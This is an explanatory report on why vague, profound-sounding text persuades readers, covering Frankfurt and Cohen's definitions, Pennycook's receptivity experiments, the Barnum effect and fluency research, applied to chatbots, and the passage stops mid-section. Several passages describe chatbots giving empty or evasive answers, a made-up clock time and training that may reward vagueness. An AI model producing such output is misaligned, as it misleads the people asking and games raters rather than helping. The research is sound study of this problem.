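# Why vague, profound-sounding AI answers convince people, and how to measure it

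## What counts as vague, profound-sounding text

Some sentences sound profound but have little content. Since about 2015, psychologists have studied how people respond to them, mostly using lines in the style of New Age self-help. The subject matters more in practice now that chatbots can write such sentences in any quantity, on any topic, in reply to ordinary questions.

In this report, vague text is text that lacks specific content, so it rules out little and can hardly be wrong. Suppose someone asks how to stop putting off a tax return. One answer might be "Set aside forty minutes on Saturday morning and use them only to find last year's return and your bank statements. If you haven't started by Sunday night, book an accountant." Another might be "Procrastination is a threshold. When you honour the resistance, it becomes the doorway through which your deeper intention arrives." The second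 sounds wiser to some people, but it doesn't tell the person what to do, on which day, for how long, or when to give up and pay somebody. If the first answer fails, perhaps because forty minutes is too short, the person will know by Sunday, whereas nothing that happens by then could count against the second.

The extreme case is the pseudo-profound statement, a grammatical sentence that suggests deep meaning but has no clear content. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate how profound such statements were. The statements, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", came from websites that string buzzwords together at random. One of the websites takes its words from the tweets of the wellness author Deepak Chopra, and Pennycook and colleagues note that one of his actual tweets, "Attention and intention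 are the mechanics of manifestation", closely resembles the random statements.

This also happens in kinds of writing other than mysticism. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbot answers, uses the term "empty rhetoric" for fluent, persuasive text that offers no actionable or factual insight. Its example is a model's line about a red car that combines "style, charm, and adventure", from which a buyer learns nothing about the car.

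### What it is easy to confuse with

Scrambled words are also meaningless, but people don't mistake them for something profound. Pennycook and colleagues compare "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" with the same words shuffled into "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract". The grammar of the first version implies that someone wrote it to communicate something, so readers look for a meaning.

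Unlike vague text, lies and factual errors are specific. In *On bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) describes lying as inserting a particular falsehood at a particular point in what someone believes. An honest error is just as specific. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) reports asking a commercial chatbot for the time in Tokyo. The chatbot had no access to a clock but answered 3:47 PM, an error anyone could catch by looking at a phone.

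Honest hedging is harder to tell apart from vagueness, since both avoid a flat assertion. "I'm not certain, but I think Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712" expresses modest confidence in a definite claim, which an encyclopedia can confirm or refute. Liang and colleagues give this example of weasel words: "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." It makes no definite claim, because the studies, results and cases are all unspecified.

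Metaphor and difficult prose can both look like empty profundity, but someone can explain what they mean in other words. Pennycook and colleagues used "A wet person does not fear the rain" as a conventionally profound saying. It means roughly that a person who has already suffered a harm has no reason to dread it. A page of tensor calculus is opaque to most people, but a physicist can restate it at greater length for a student. Its technical terms help convey the point, unlike jargon in the sense of technical vocabulary that the reader does not need.

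### Two definitions: the speaker's attitude and the text's clarity

Philosophers have offered two main accounts of what is wrong with empty talk. Frankfurt gave the first in a 1986 essay, which he builds on an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein's friend Fania Pascal had just had her tonsils out, and she told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. He was disgusted and replied that she did not know what such a dog feels like. On Frankfurt's reading, Pascal was neither lying nor talking gibberish, since she did feel bad and the phrase conveys that, but Wittgenstein objected that she was not even trying to get the description right. Frankfurt takes this "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to steer people away from it, a bullshitter ignores the truth and hides that he is ignoring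 it.

Bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, can be true and perfectly clear, because the fault is in how it was made, as with a counterfeit banknote. Frankfurt rejects the dictionary's word "nonsense" because he does not think bull has to be deficient in meaning.

G. A. Cohen replied in *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002) that this account leaves out the kind of bullshit he met in academic life. An honest student who cares about the truth may read an impenetrable sentence, believe it and repeat it, and the result is still bullshit. Cohen therefore looked for the fault in the text. He proposed "unclarifiable unclarity", meaning that the text is obscure and any apparent success in making it clear produces something no longer recognisable as a version of the original. A defence of Hegel against the charge should therefore show that what he wrote makes sense, since evidence of his sincerity would be irrelevant.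 Cohen also thought it fairer to criticise the product, because critics usually cannot see the process behind it.

Pennycook and colleagues based their research on Frankfurt's definition, and their statements are certain to meet it because they were randomly generated. Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Bullshit Receptivity*, accepts this but argues that it explains nothing about the people rating the statements, who respond to the sentences in front of them. The ratings measure whether people find unclarifiable statements profound. A post on the Oxford blog *Practical Ethics*, *the weaponization of bullshit* (2022), made the same complaint, arguing that the research should have cited Cohen rather than Frankfurt because Chopra may care deeply whether what he says is true. This criticism seems right, because a sentence's origin can matter a great deal for blame but cannot explain the reaction of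 a reader who does not know it.

The choice of definition matters even more for chatbots, because Frankfurt's requires deciding whether a model has any attitude to truth, and there is no agreement on that. Liang and colleagues treat models as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, because one can observe which outcomes a model favours and what probability it assigns to a statement. Their "Bullshit Index" compares that probability with what the model asserts. They cite Bergstrom and Ogbunu for the contrary view, that a model has no beliefs in any meaningful sense and only its designers' intent counts. They also cite a distinction that Hicks and colleagues drew in 2024 between "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives, and "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth.

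The soft version covers too much, although it seems to let us apply Frankfurt's account to a machine without assuming it has a mind. If a model is indifferent to truth, then both answers about the tax return are soft bullshit, even the useful one. Cohen's definition separates them, and applying it doesn't require deciding what, if anything, the model intends.

Cohen's definition does not cover every fault in a chatbot's output. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) finds that when a model says sorry, the problem lies with the agent producing the sentences, not with the sentences themselves. Cohen could accept that, since he claims to describe only one kind of bullshit among several. Frankfurt's objection is more basic. According to Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), he asked what counts as "clear", a word Cohen expressly declines to define, and how unclear a text must be to qualify. He added that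 a text may seem absurd at first because it is original and complex, and scholars may make sense of it later. These are fair objections to "unclarifiable" as a final verdict on a philosopher's life work. They have less force when the label is applied to a two-sentence reply to a practical question, provided there is some procedure for checking it.

### Three tests of emptiness

Asking people directly whether a text is bullshit doesn't produce consistent answers. Liang and colleagues had people label chatbot answers for empty rhetoric, weasel words and similar faults, in two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants. The labellers agreed only slightly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Narrower questions at least make it clearer what people disagree about.

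One test for vague, profound-sounding text is whether anyone can restate it plainly without changing its claim. In *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, Craig Dalton (2016) tried this with "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", a sentence that a computer had assembled at random. He explained that in Buddhism, "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them. The paraphrase is reasonable, but Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) replied in *It's still bullshit* that the reader had constructed this meaning, and that they had expected people to find meaning in such sentences. One way to settle such a dispute is to collect paraphrases from several readers separately. If the meaning is in the sentence, the paraphrases should roughly agree. For this sentence, a Buddhist and a physicist would probably give different ones.

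**Does the negation sound equally wise?** Cohen gives a sufficient condition for unclarity, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown. If adding or removing a "not" leaves a text exactly as plausible, the reader has not grasped anything it asserts. The lofty answer would sound just as wise if it said "Procrastination is not a threshold", whereas adding "not" to "Set aside forty minutes on Saturday" changes the advice.

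The test can mistake clear statements for vague ones in two ways. First, someone who knows no biochemistry will find a claim about an enzyme and its negation equally plausible because they lack the knowledge to judge either. Burdge, in *Meaning in Gibberish*, suspects that most accusations of this kind of bullshit come from people judging a field they do not know. Second, proverbs such as "opposites attract" and "birds of a feather flock together" both sound wise and are each clear, even though they cannot both be right as general rules.

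**What would show it to be false?** The proverbs pass this test, despite their figurative wording. *Putting Proverbs to the Test* (Gamble, Turner-Cobb and colleagues) describes a course in which psychology students turned well-known proverbs into hypotheses, recruited participants and analysed the data. Some clear sentences fail it. Cohen borrows an example from David Miller, the claim that everyone now spends much more time thinking about sex than people did a hundred years ago. That claim is easy to understand, but nobody can check it. Moral claims and definitions also fail, because they don't predict anything. A text can therefore fail one test without being empty, but one that fails all three when a competent reader applies them probably has no content.

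Zen sayings are hard to classify. In the koans, short teaching stories from the Chinese Chan school that became Zen in Japan, students ask what Buddha is. Burdge quotes one teacher who replies that "the very mind is Buddha" and another, in the same collection, who replies that "mind is not Buddha". Neither answer is presented as wrong. By the negation test, both are empty. Burdge accepts that result but denies that it is a criticism, arguing that the contradiction is meant to loosen the student's attachment to language.

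Cohen did not want to count good poetry as bullshit, so he exempted unclarifiable texts that are valuable for their suggestiveness, which stimulate thought and reward more than one reading. Burdge finds this exemption unstable because the physicist Alan Sokal's 1996 spoof article, which a journal published in earnest, was suggestive in the same way, yet Cohen still counts it as bullshit.

Burdge has a point if we can judge only the text, but with a chatbot we can also look at the question. A student who asks a Zen master about Buddha is prepared for a puzzling answer, while someone who needs help finishing a tax return is not. Looking at the question doesn't require knowing the writer's intentions, which Cohen wanted to avoid relying on, because the question is as visible as the answer.

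Not all poetry counts as vague, either. Frankfurt quotes a verse by Longfellow about builders who took the greatest care even over parts that nobody would see. He easily restates it as the claim that craftsmen did not cut corners, which a historian could dispute. But Dalton, who defends lines like Kahlil Gibran's "Beauty is eternity gazing at itself in a mirror", admits that he cannot propose a literal interpretation of it, and the line would work about as well if eternity were turning away from the mirror. It may still be worth reading, but it would be useless as a reply to someone who wanted information.

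### How developers make a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it becomes good at estimating which word, or piece of a word, comes next. To write, it picks one of the more likely continuations, adds it to the text and repeats. At this stage, the program matches the style of the text it is continuing. It tends to continue a passage that opens like a sermon in the same style, because such passages usually continue that way in the training text. Nothing in this procedure directly checks whether a sentence has content.

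Preference training comes next. Developers adjust the model to give answers that people rate highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which DeVilling describes in three stages. First, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Then human raters choose the better answer from each of many pairs, and developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. Finally, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce more answers like those that score well. Language models can also replace the human raters. Outside training, researchers often use a language model to rate or compare answers in an evaluation, and a model in that role is called a model judge. For mathematics and code, developers can reward answers that pass an automatic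 check. No such check exists for advice about procrastination, so the reward depends on what a human or machine rater likes.

The suspicion that chatbots give empty answers because people reward them for it raises three questions, which need different kinds of evidence. Do readers rate vague, profound-sounding text as deeper or more helpful than its content warrants? Do models produce it when nobody has asked for a mystical or academic style? Does training reward it, so that when two answers differ only in vagueness, raters and reward models score the vaguer one higher? The third answer could be no even if the first two are yes. A model could write lofty prose because its user did, or because its training text is full of it, and then changing what raters reward would not remove the cause.

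## Experiments in which people rate how deep a statement is

Testing whether readers see more depth in a text than its content warrants requires text with hardly any content. Randomly generated sentences come close, because nobody meant anything by them. Pennycook and colleagues used such sentences in four studies in 2015. Most later researchers have reused the sentences, the rating scale or both. A student project in AMSI's *Can AI be profound?* ran similar material through a language model.

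### Ten random sentences and 280 students

For Study 1, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 280 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo in Canada, who took part online for course credit. The researchers took ten sentences from two websites. One, built on Chopra's vocabulary, produced "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". The other, the New Age Bullshit Generator, uses a list of profound-sounding words that its author, Seb Pearce, compiled. One of its sentences is about "a self-aware blossoming of being" that will bring us into line with "the nexus itself".

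The researchers told the students that they wanted to know "how people experience the profound" and that the statements came from "relevant websites". They asked the students to think for a moment about what each statement might mean and then rate how profound it was, with profound defined as "of deep meaning; of great and broadly inclusive significance". The scale ran from 1 (not at all profound) through 2 (somewhat), 3 (fairly) and 4 (definitely) to 5 (very profound). A person's receptivity score is the average of these ratings.

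The mean score was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27% of the students averaged above 3 and only 18% averaged below 2. Random clicking could explain some of the high scores, since it would produce an average of 3 and 99 of the students failed an attention check. But the ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of .82. This measure of reliability approaches 1 when people who rate one sentence highly also rate the others highly, which would not happen if they were clicking at random. The results were also similar when the researchers excluded everyone who failed the check.

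The students also took several tests. One was the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of word problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Students who did better on this test gave the random sentences lower ratings (a correlation of −.33), and so did students with larger vocabularies (−.37). Both correlations are moderate. Vocabulary accounts for about 14% of the variation in receptivity scores, so plenty of students with large vocabularies still found the sentences deep.

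The table below gives the correlations with the receptivity score across all four studies, with the number of people analysed in each.

| Measure | Study 1 (279) | Study 2 (187) | Study 3 (114) | Study 4 (232) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | −.33 | – | – | – |
| Problems based on common reasoning errors | −.28 | −.34 | −.33 | −.21 |
| Verbal intelligence (vocabulary) | −.37 | −.30 | – | – |
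| Numeracy | −.13 | −.25 | – | – |
| Fluid intelligence | – | −.27 | – | – |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | – | −.13 (not significant) | – | – |
| Faith in intuition | – | .30 | – | – |
| Taking metaphors literally | .31 | .45 | – | – |
| Religious belief | .27 | .27 | – | – |
| Paranormal belief | – | .35 | – | .30 |
| Belief in conspiracies | – | – | – | .17 |
| Belief in alternative medicine | – | – | – | .24 |

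"Taking metaphors literally" is a measure of what psychologists call ontological confusion. People score high if they think sentences such as "A rock lives for a long time" are literally true.

The 2.6 rating is probably higher than people would give such a sentence if they came across it on their own. Participants had instructions to look for a meaning, and the mention of "relevant websites" implied that somebody had thought the statements worth collecting. The scale also favors higher ratings, since four of its five options grant some profundity and none means "I don't understand this". Pennycook and colleagues accept that people may assume a statement in a psychology study was written to convey something. None of their four studies varied the instructions, so the size of the effect is unknown. This matters less when comparing two kinds of statement, because the same instructions apply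 to both. The expectation of meaning may not be wholly artificial either, since someone who asks a chatbot a question also expects the reply to mean something.

Study 2 checked whether the findings held for sentences that a person had published. The researchers recruited and paid 198 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 187. Participants rated twenty random sentences and ten of Chopra's tweets, which the researchers had chosen for their vagueness and presented without his name. The tweets scored a little higher, at 2.77 against 2.46, and people who rated one set highly tended to rate the other highly too (a correlation of .88). The correlation is strong evidence that readers respond to the two sets in the same way. It doesn't prove that the tweets are meaningless, because the random sentences use Chopra's vocabulary, and a taste for that vocabulary would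 raise both ratings.

### Generous readers and undiscerning ones

Pennycook and colleagues proposed two explanations for high ratings. The first is that people are biased toward accepting any statement as meaningful. This draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued, following Spinoza, that people must briefly believe a statement to understand it, and that rejecting it takes further effort. The second is that people fail to notice when a statement lacks meaning. A reader who cannot make sense of a sentence may blame themselves and conclude that it is deep, while a more reflective reader would suspect that the sentence is meaningless.

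A receptivity score mixes the two. Imagine four people who each rate some random sentences and some real aphorisms:

| Reader | Random sentences (receptivity score) | Real aphorisms | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Chloe | 3.1 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Dan | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

Discernment, the gap between a person's ratings of the aphorisms and of the random sentences, shows differences that the receptivity score misses. Pennycook and colleagues call it "bullshit sensitivity". Anna and Ben rate the aphorisms equally highly, but Anna rates the random sentences almost as high. Chloe has the same receptivity score as Anna, but she rates both kinds of statement generously and separates them as well as Ben does. Dan rates everything low, so his low receptivity score isn't evidence of good judgement.

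In Study 3, 114 people rated ten random sentences, ten Chopra tweets, ten motivational quotations, such as "A river cuts through a rock, not because of its power but its persistence", and ten mundane facts, such as "Most people enjoy some sort of music". The quotations averaged 3.05, the random sentences and tweets together 2.72, and the mundane facts 1.44. Participants rated the quotations only a third of a point deeper than the vague statements, and they rated the vague statements far above plain facts whose meaning was clear.

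Some of this was generosity in rating. Twenty-two people found even the mundane facts somewhat profound, and they also rated the vague statements higher than everyone else did. But generosity doesn't seem to explain all of it. People who did better on the reasoning problems rated the vague statements lower (a correlation of −.33) but rated the quotations only slightly lower (−.12, not significant), so their discernment was a little better (.23).

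Study 4 was a cleaner test and gave a weaker result. It dropped the tweets and the mundane facts, and 232 people rated ten random sentences and ten quotations in mixed order. The gap between the average ratings was much larger (3.13 against 2.29), but the correlation between reasoning and discernment fell to .10, which is not significant. It reached .19 only when the researchers excluded everyone who had heard of Chopra. The correlation fell mainly because good reasoners also rated the real quotations slightly lower (a correlation of −.14), so the subtraction cancelled much of the effect. Difference scores are also noisier than the ratings they come from, but this matters less. From the figures in the paper, the reliability of discernment in Study 4 works out at about .75, against .89 for the receptivity score, which would weaken a correlation by less than 10%.

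The links with belief shrank in a similar way. Belief in conspiracies and belief in alternative medicine were both associated with higher receptivity scores, but neither was clearly related to discernment (−.03 and −.08). Only paranormal belief was (−.21). A study that reports only receptivity may therefore be identifying people who rate statements highly in general.

How much of the score is generosity seems to vary with the sample and the materials. If it were all generosity, ratings of nonsense and of real aphorisms would correlate almost perfectly. In Studies 3 and 4 the correlations were .38 and .43. Pfattheicher and Schindler (2016), in *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound*, found .52. Erlandsson and colleagues (2018), who wrote seven sentences of each kind in Swedish for *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*, found .21, but they asked how "meaningful and worth considering"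 each sentence was rather than how profound it was. Later work on individual differences is also divided. A researcher who studied 297 students told ZME Science that an inability to discriminate matters more than generosity, while a meta-analysis covered in PsyPost's *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* found that intuitive thinkers also rate mundane and motivational statements higher.

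Discernment scores depend heavily on the comparison items. The motivational quotations use plain language and images such as rivers and rain, while the random sentences are full of New Age abstractions. Someone who can't stand that vocabulary will get a high discernment score without checking whether a sentence means anything. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the measure needs control items that match the nonsense more closely. A badly chosen comparison can even reverse the result. In a Slovenian study, Rižnar and Suklan found that people rated many nonsense statements as substantially more profound than three statements by Voltaire, Einstein and Robinson. They suggest that participants either did not want to struggle to work out what the sentences meant or assumed, to save face, that they must mean something.

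### Whether the readers were finding real meaning

Dalton disputes the assumption behind these experiments that a high rating for a random sentence is a mistake. He read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade. She found it interesting and asked who had said it. After he told her that a computer had, she continued to enjoy thinking about it. Dalton argues that if a sentence helps someone see the world differently, it doesn't matter whether a sage or a computer produced it. A waterfall can have the same effect, although it has no intentions. He compares the sentences with Zen koans and with John Cage's chance-based music.

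Dalton also objects to how the researchers measured the response. He thinks that readers need minutes, perhaps days, to contemplate such a sentence, and that researchers should observe what happens in the reader's mind. He suggests that the people who gave high ratings may have been more "Eastern" in their thinking, and more willing to keep thinking about a paradox than to reject it.

Pennycook and colleagues replied that they had expected readers to construct meanings. They also drew a prediction from Dalton's view. If careful readers can find meaning in the sentences, reflective and verbally skilled people should find more of it, but those people gave lower ratings. Perhaps only some of the sentences have meaning to find, since Dalton himself found none in one about "the quantum soup itself". So the researchers returned to the twenty random sentences in Study 2 and compared the five with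 the highest average ratings, such as "Perceptual reality transcends subtle truth", with the five with the lowest, such as "The future explains irrational facts". Good reasoners marked down the top five more strongly (−.36) than the bottom five (−.23), the opposite of what Dalton's view seems to imply.

This is a good argument against the idea that clever readers were spotting something others had missed. It's less decisive against Dalton's main point, because people solve the reasoning problems by catching a tempting error, and that skill may have little to do with contemplation. The average ratings for the two sets of sentences were also fairly close, at 2.57 to 2.87 for one and 2.16 to 2.31 for the other.

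Asking people to explain themselves gives more direct evidence, but Pennycook and colleagues did not do this. *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports on three studies by Shane Littrell and others in which people had to think critically about their reasons and be able to explain them. This lowered their ratings of pseudo-profound statements. If the statements had a meaning that became clearer with attention, one would expect ratings to go up. Dalton could answer that explaining is the wrong kind of attention, and he does warn that looking for a literal meaning may be counterproductive. But if the benefit of a sentence disappears when the reader tries to say what it means, the sentence may still be good for meditation, but the reader has not learned anything from it.

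### Nonsense physics and astrology-book sketches

These results might have been specific to New Age language. Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020), in *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, tested scientific language instead. They replaced the central words in ten real laws of physics with random entries from a physics glossary. According to one of the resulting sentences, there are no transverse waves when "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon" equals its "scattered matrix". In a check, 200 people rated these sentences as sounding very scientific (4.59 out of 5) but not very profound (1.93), and the New Age sentences as sounding more profound (3.68) than scientific (2.15).

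Across three studies, 1,948 Americans rated how truthful the physics nonsense was and how profound the New Age nonsense was. The two ratings correlated at .60, although Evans and colleagues had expected them to be unrelated or even negatively related. The overall pattern of results held after they statistically controlled for some people's tendency to agree with any questionnaire item. So receptivity to nonsense isn't only a taste for mysticism, and someone unmoved by talk of cosmic wholeness may still be impressed by physics jargon.

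People could hardly tell fake physics from real physics. In the two studies that included ten genuine laws, the genuine ones averaged 3.01 for truthfulness and the fakes 2.75. This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it may seem, because the genuine laws are also hard to understand without training. One of them is a formal statement of the second law of thermodynamics, about a "cyclic transformation" that turns heat from a single source into work. A rating near 3 may well mean a reasonable "I can't tell". Knowing some science did not obviously help. In the third study, scores on a seven-question science quiz had no significant relationship with belief in the fakes, but the quiz was easy, with items such as whether the centre of the Earth is very hot. Explaining does not seem to help either, since it had no effect on scientific nonsense in the studies by Littrell and others.

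Vague text can impress people even when it is intelligible. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer describes giving 39 students in his introductory class a personality test and, a week later, a typed personality sketch with each student's name on it. The students didn't know that the sketches were all identical. Forer had taken most of the sketch's thirteen statements from a newsstand astrology book. Thirty-eight students marked "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" as true of them, and 34 accepted a statement that the reader is sometimes extroverted and sometimes introverted.

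On a scale from 0 to 5, the students gave the sketch an average of 4.3 for revealing their basic characteristics. They rated the test even more highly, with 38 of the 39 giving it a 4 or 5. One student accepted only five of the thirteen statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. The number of statements that students accepted was not significantly related to their rating of the test. Some vague statements that seemed to fit were enough to make them trust the test that had supposedly produced them.

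Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum, and Pennycook and colleagues cite it as a prominent example of the bias toward acceptance. Unlike "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which has no clear meaning, "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" is clear and true of nearly everybody. Readers remember particular times they criticized themselves and credit the sketch with insight about those occasions. Much vague advice probably works the same way, since a person who hears that they have been neglecting their own needs can usually think of an example.

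Forer's demonstration, like a receptivity score, lacks a comparison. He had no accurate, individual sketches, so his ratings can't show whether the students would have preferred a real description of themselves. He did notice that people are worse at judging a sketch as a whole than at judging its statements one by one, which is useful for designing evaluations. Three weeks later, he asked 32 of the students to recall their ratings. Eight remembered rating the sketch lower than they had, and none remembered rating it higher.

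### Adding an author's name

Pennycook and colleagues left their statements anonymous, but readers outside a laboratory usually have some idea who is speaking. In *Who said it?* (2020), Gligorić and Vilotijević had people rate statements presented alone, with a famous author's name attached, or inside a short story. The name made nonsense seem more profound. Its effect on meaningful quotations was inconsistent, perhaps because readers who can judge a sentence by its content rely less on the name.

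The largest experiment of this kind, reported by Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, had 10,195 participants in 24 countries. Each participant read two meaningless statements, which came from the New Age Bullshit Generator according to Scimex's *'Pseudo-profound bullsh\*t' seems more credible*. One statement appeared with the name and photograph of a spiritual authority, "Saul J. Adrian", against a background of stars. The other appeared with the name and photograph of a particle physicist, "Edward K. Leal", in front of a chalkboard. The researchers invented both men and randomly paired them with the statements.

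On a seven-point scale, people rated the physicist's statement 0.70 points more credible than the guru's. The physicist's statement was rated higher in every country, and religious people also favoured it, though by a smaller margin. About 76% of participants rated the physicist's nonsense at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. Hoogeveen and colleagues caution that the most typical answer was the midpoint itself, which people may have chosen to avoid passing judgement. They also point out that it can be reasonable to trust a competent source about something one can't evaluate, which is how most people come to believe that vaccines work. Since no statement was shown without a source, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from trust in the physicist and how much from distrust of the guru.

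In an undergraduate thesis supervised by Pennycook, *Are we more receptive to bullshit when it comes from a source we trust?*, Brogden (2020) compared ratings with and without a named source and found no direct difference. One unpublished thesis doesn't outweigh the larger studies that found an effect, but it is a reason to doubt that naming just any source is enough to change ratings.

No one appears to have published the obvious experiment for chatbots, which is to show participants pseudo-profound statements and tell only some participants that an AI wrote them.

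The closest evidence is about art. In *Humans versus AI*, researchers showed people AI-made paintings, each randomly labelled as the work of a human or an AI. People rated the paintings lower when they carried the AI label, and the difference was larger for profundity and worth than for surface qualities. The same seems to be true of writing, at least literary writing. According to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, thousands of readers rated the same ChatGPT poems and stories lower when they believed a machine had written them.

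Labeling a text as AI-generated matters much less when the text is factual. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, the label lowered ratings of headlines by 0.17 points on a six-point scale. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, about 390 people read texts marked as AI-made, and about as many read the same texts with no source given. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the texts or felt they had understood them.

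If an AI label affects pseudo-profound sentences the way it affects poems and paintings, it should make them seem less deep. But the participants in these experiments had not chosen to consult a machine. People who ask a chatbot a personal question already know that a machine is answering and have decided that its answer is worth having, so the label may lower their ratings less.

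## Experiments on easy reading and obscure wording

People rate randomly generated sentences as fairly deep, but the ratings don't show which property of the sentences impresses them. Some experiments suggest that people trust and like text that is easy to take in, while others suggest that they admire text they can't understand. Both effects could make "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" impressive, because its four words are fairly familiar but the sentence has no clear meaning.

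### How ease turns into belief

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easy a text feels to take in. Suppose someone reads "Osorno is in Chile" in dark blue letters on a white screen. The letters stand out, so she reads the sentence quickly and faintly senses that it was easy, but she doesn't notice that the colour was the reason. A researcher then asks her whether the statement is true. She has never heard of Osorno and has little else to go on, so she takes this ease as a sign that the statement is true.

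Judging a statement by how easy it is to read is often sensible, because familiar statements are easy to read and mostly true. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) argues that people learn from this correlation to treat ease as a sign of truth. This misleads them when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as the colour of the letters. Schwarz and colleagues (2020) review similar effects on judgements of popularity, trust, risk and beauty.

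### Legible letters, repeated claims and rhymes

The Osorno example follows the design of *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), in which 229 undergraduates judged whether 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" were true. Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged statements true more often when they were easier to see, but the effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

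Making a statement easier to read may not reliably make it seem truer. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found in two online studies that colour contrast had no effect on judged truth. A sudden switch from hard-to-read to easy-to-read statements had no effect either, although an earlier experiment had found one. People did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours made reading easier without changing what people believed. After pooling their data with the published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

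Repetition has a larger and better-established effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a set of trivia statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later, they rate a mix of those statements and new ones, and tend to rate the repeated ones as truer. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for a suspicious shortage of small studies with null or negative results, they estimate that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. Hassan and Barber showed people some statements up to 27 times and found that truth ratings kept rising with the number of repetitions.

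According to the research that Ye and colleagues review, neither knowing the relevant facts nor being paid to be accurate reliably protects people from the effect. Having people judge whether a statement is accurate the first time they see it does help. Repetition has no reliable effect on extremely implausible statements.

It is less clear that repetition makes a statement seem truer by making it easier to read. Ye and colleagues describe a rival explanation, the referential theory, which holds that a statement seems true when it activates concepts in memory that fit together, and that repetition strengthens the links between those concepts. They cite work by Udry and Barber suggesting that a statement doesn't seem any truer when earlier statements used the same concepts in inconsistent ways. If that is right, reading "wholeness" and "infinite" in a hundred unrelated sentences won't make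 the next sentence that uses them seem truer.

*The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* gives another reason for doubt. It reports two experiments in which participants learned to associate ease with falsehood. The usual link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when the training used repetition than when it used colour contrast, and a reversal learned with colours did not carry over to repeated statements. So people partly learn what to conclude from a feeling of ease, and ease from one source may not be interchangeable with ease from another.

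Rhyme is more relevant to profound-sounding prose because it is a property of the wording. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) took thirty unfamiliar rhyming sayings from dictionaries of aphorisms and proverbs. For each one, they wrote two versions that replaced a rhyming word with a synonym, so that "Woes unite foes" became "Misfortunes unite foes" or "Woes unite enemies". In a preliminary check, twenty students saw no difference in meaning between the versions. Sixty other students then each read ten sayings in the original form and twenty in an altered form, never seeing two versions of the same saying, and rated each on a nine-point scale for how accurately it described human behaviour.

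The rhyming sayings averaged 6.38 for accuracy, compared with 5.15 and 5.33 for the two sets of altered versions. When the researchers asked whether rhyming sayings describe behaviour more accurately, all sixty students said no. In a later experiment, reported in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the advantage shrank when people were cautioned to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning.

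The students did not find the rhyming versions easier to understand. Comprehensibility averaged 7.06 for the originals and 6.83 and 7.11 for the altered versions. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggest that people use beauty as a rough guide to truth, a habit they named after Keats's line equating the two. Ease could still be involved if rhyme makes the sound of a sentence easier to process without making its meaning clearer. But some of the substitutions did more than remove a rhyme. "Great spenders are bad lenders" became "Great spenders are bad loaners", which is awkward English, and a garden "full of weeds" became one that is "overgrown", which loses the image of weeds as well as the rhyme. Part of the difference may therefore come from clumsy editing.

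### Why a hard text can seem deep

People sometimes admire philosophers for being hard to understand, so ease of reading can't be the only thing they reward. The anthropologist Dan Sperber saw much of this admiration while living in the Paris of Sartre, Lacan and Derrida. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), he argues that readers too often judge something profound when they have failed to grasp it. His explanation starts from how people understand ordinary speech, and he gives it in more detail in a French version, *L'Effet-Gourou* (2009).

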